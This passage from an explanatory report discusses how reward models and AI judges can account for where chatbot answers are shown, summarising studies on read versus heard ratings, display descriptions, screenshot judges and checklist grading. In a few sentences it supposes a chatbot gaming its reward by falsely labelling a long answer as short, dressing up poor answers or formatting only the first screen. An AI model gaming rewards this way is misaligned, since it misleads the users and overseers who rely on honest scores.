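In the earlier example, readers with a rendered web page and readers at a terminal had opposite preferences, so a model that didn't take the display as an input learned a gap of zero from an equal mix of their votes. With the display as an input, it can learn a gap of +0.85 for the web page and −0.85 for the terminal from the same votes.

Developers can provide this information through the labels, the judge's prompt or an image:

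| Method | What it needs | Added cost | Problem with a new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the display with each label | A field for the display and its width | Very little for new votes | There are no labels for it yet |
| Show raters the intended display | Raters using phones, terminals or audio | New labels, which take longer for audio | Raters have to start again |
| Name the display in the judge's prompt | An accurate description | A few extra tokens per verdict | The judge may guess its effects wrongly |
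| Give the judge a screenshot | A renderer and a judge that accepts images | Rendering and processing every answer | Someone has to build a renderer for it |

Recording the display used for each rating is the easiest method, but the labels would mix the effects of the display with the effects of the people and questions that go with it. Assigning raters to displays at random would separate these effects.

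The recorded display can also differ from the one where the text is finally used. For example, someone might vote for a draft complaint on a web page and then paste it into a plain-text contact form.

### The same answers on different displays

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, found evidence that labels for one display can be a poor substitute for labels for another. They took 100 prompts, each with two chatbot answers, from an existing conversation dataset. They randomly assigned 106 people to read the answers or hear them in a synthetic voice. After exclusions, each answer had about nine ratings from readers and about nine from listeners.

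Readers and listeners gave the higher average rating to the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts. Some of the disagreements must have been over answers of nearly equal quality, where two groups of readers might also have disagreed. Agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with a clear winner.

The researchers found no single shift that applied to every prompt. Hearing the answers strengthened the preference for one answer on some prompts and weakened or reversed it on others. If this is typical, developers can't turn readers' labels into listeners' labels by subtracting a fixed amount. The preferred answer changed most often for prompts that made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation (68%, compared with 35% for the rest). Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, but the effect was weaker among listeners.

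The study didn't vary formatting, so it is stronger evidence for recording whether people read or heard an answer than for recording whether they saw rendered Markdown. Comparisons also took longer by ear, averaging 136 seconds each for audio and 79 for text.

Converting ratings into preference labels may also require different cutoffs for different displays. When listeners declared a winner, their ratings of the two answers differed by an average of 27.9 points out of 100, compared with 41.7 for readers. A developer who applied a cutoff chosen for readers could count many of the listeners' preferences as ties.

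### Describing the display to a judge

Two 2024 studies tested whether judges use added context. Neither included displays, but some of their results concern formatting or would apply to a description of a display.

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) gave human and AI judges follow-up questions and answers about what a user wanted. Some were about format, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions or a summary. With this context, the share of judges' written explanations that relied on surface features, including formatting and length, fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. The explanations may not fully reflect why the judges chose as they did, but the choices changed too. GPT-4o lost to Gemini 1.5 Flash without the context, but beat it when both the chatbots and the judges had the context. Perhaps judges rely less on appearance when they have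 a better way to tell which answer suits the user.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built a dataset in which the better of two answers depends on the context. They wrote the context either as criteria for a good answer or as a description of the user's situation. GPT-4 Turbo chose the better answer 90.1% of the time when given criteria and 74.8% when given a situation. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 86.7% and 74.9%.

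A prompt with only "the user is on a voice call" is like the second kind of context, because the judge has to work out what that means for a table. Adding that the listener can't see the answer or look back at an earlier number would probably help.

Further training on such pairs raised the smaller model's accuracy to 98.5% with criteria and 96.2% with situations. On another group's dataset, which supplied context through system prompts, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.7%. This suggests that the training carries over to some unfamiliar contexts. A developer could build similar pairs for displays, in which the egg table is the correct choice for a web page and the egg sentences are correct for a voice call.

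The description of the display might generalize better if it gave properties, such as 40 characters per line and no Markdown rendering, instead of a name like "smartwatch". A reward model that had never seen a label for a smartwatch might still have learned how a narrow screen affects tables. A chatbot could try to exploit the description, for example by opening a long answer with "Here is a short answer that's easy to listen to".

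### Showing the page to a judge

A judge that sees a screenshot doesn't have to predict how Markdown will look. *DocReward* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward model that scores images, though of document pages instead of chatbot answers.

DocReward was trained with the usual Bradley–Terry loss on 117,108 pairs of documents, drawn from Word documents written by people and versions that AI models produced with the same text but different layouts. On 1,443 pairs labeled by people, the larger version of DocReward agreed with the labels 82.3% of the time, compared with 67.7% for GPT-5 when both scored each document separately. The text was the same within each pair, so this is good evidence that a model can learn layout preferences from images.

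For training, the researchers checked a sample of 100 and then assumed that the human-written original always had a better layout than the generated versions. Another AI model ranked the generated versions by comparing them with the original. DocReward may therefore give higher scores to whatever makes a page look like an ordinary Word document. It would need other training data to score a chat answer on a phone.

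It also doesn't measure how good the text is, so a developer would have to combine it with a reward for content. Otherwise, a chatbot could raise its score by making a poor answer look tidy. For a long answer, the developer would also have to decide whether to show the judge the first screen or the whole answer. If the judge saw only the first screen, a chatbot could learn to put all its careful formatting there.

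Evidence from related tasks is mixed. *WebVR* (2026) tests how well models recreate a web page from a video. An AI judge agreed with people 79.3% of the time when it saw a video of the result, 76.7% when it read only the code, and most often when it had both. The judge with only the code could give a high score to a page that came out blank, which an image would make obvious.

In *BrowserArena* (2025), which compares AI agents on web tasks, adding screen recordings to the written record lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people from 79% to 68%. There were only 25 tasks, so the drop amounts to about three verdicts and could be chance. Still, giving an AI judge more to look at may not make it more accurate. To find out, developers would need to compare its verdicts with those of people looking at the same display.

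### When the reward ignores an instruction

Surface-aware rewards are needed even if a developer can tell the chatbot where its answer will appear, because the reward during training has to favor answers that follow that instruction. If the prompt includes "no tables, this is a voice call" and the reward model still scores an answer with a table 0.4 higher, training will teach the chatbot to ignore the instruction.

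Suppose a chatbot follows the instruction 98% of the time before training, and β is 0.1. Under the KL formula, the share of answers with a table would change like this:

| Reward during training | Table's lead | Answers with a table afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction and favors tables | +0.4 | 53% |
| Format-blind | 0 | 2% |
| Surface-aware | −0.8 | Less than 0.001% |

Real training usually stops well short of these values. The format-blind reward does better here than in the egg example because the chatbot already behaves correctly on voice calls, and a gap of zero doesn't change that behavior. If instructions already work well, a developer may only need a reward that doesn't undo their effect.

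Pitis and colleagues tested how readily judges and reward models ignore instructions. They took 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and added a criterion that worse answers should be rated higher. The reward model UltraRM still agreed with people's original preferences 71.9% of the time, compared with 77.1% without the added context. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 72.0% to 39.3%, but it would have fallen to 28% if the judge had reversed all its choices. Even the model with extra training on context fell only to 51.8%.

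The results show that a reward model can score answers almost as if an instruction in its input weren't there. Current judges may still follow display instructions well, since the models tested are old and a request to reward bad answers is much stranger than a request to avoid tables.

Breaking the instruction into a checklist makes a broken display rule easier to detect. In one task in *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, the judge decides whether an answer meets each requirement, and the answer's score is the share it meets. But with ten requirements, an answer that breaks only the rule against tables gets 0.9, the same as one that misses only a minor request about tone. A developer could instead reject any answer that breaks a display rule. A simple program could check for tables without a judge by looking for rows of vertical bars.

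Developers could test whether a judge takes the display into account by giving it pairs like the two egg answers twice, changing only the description of the display. A judge that ignored the description would choose the same answer both times, so it would be right half the time but never right on both displays for the same pair. The test should include some displays that the judge wasn't trained on.
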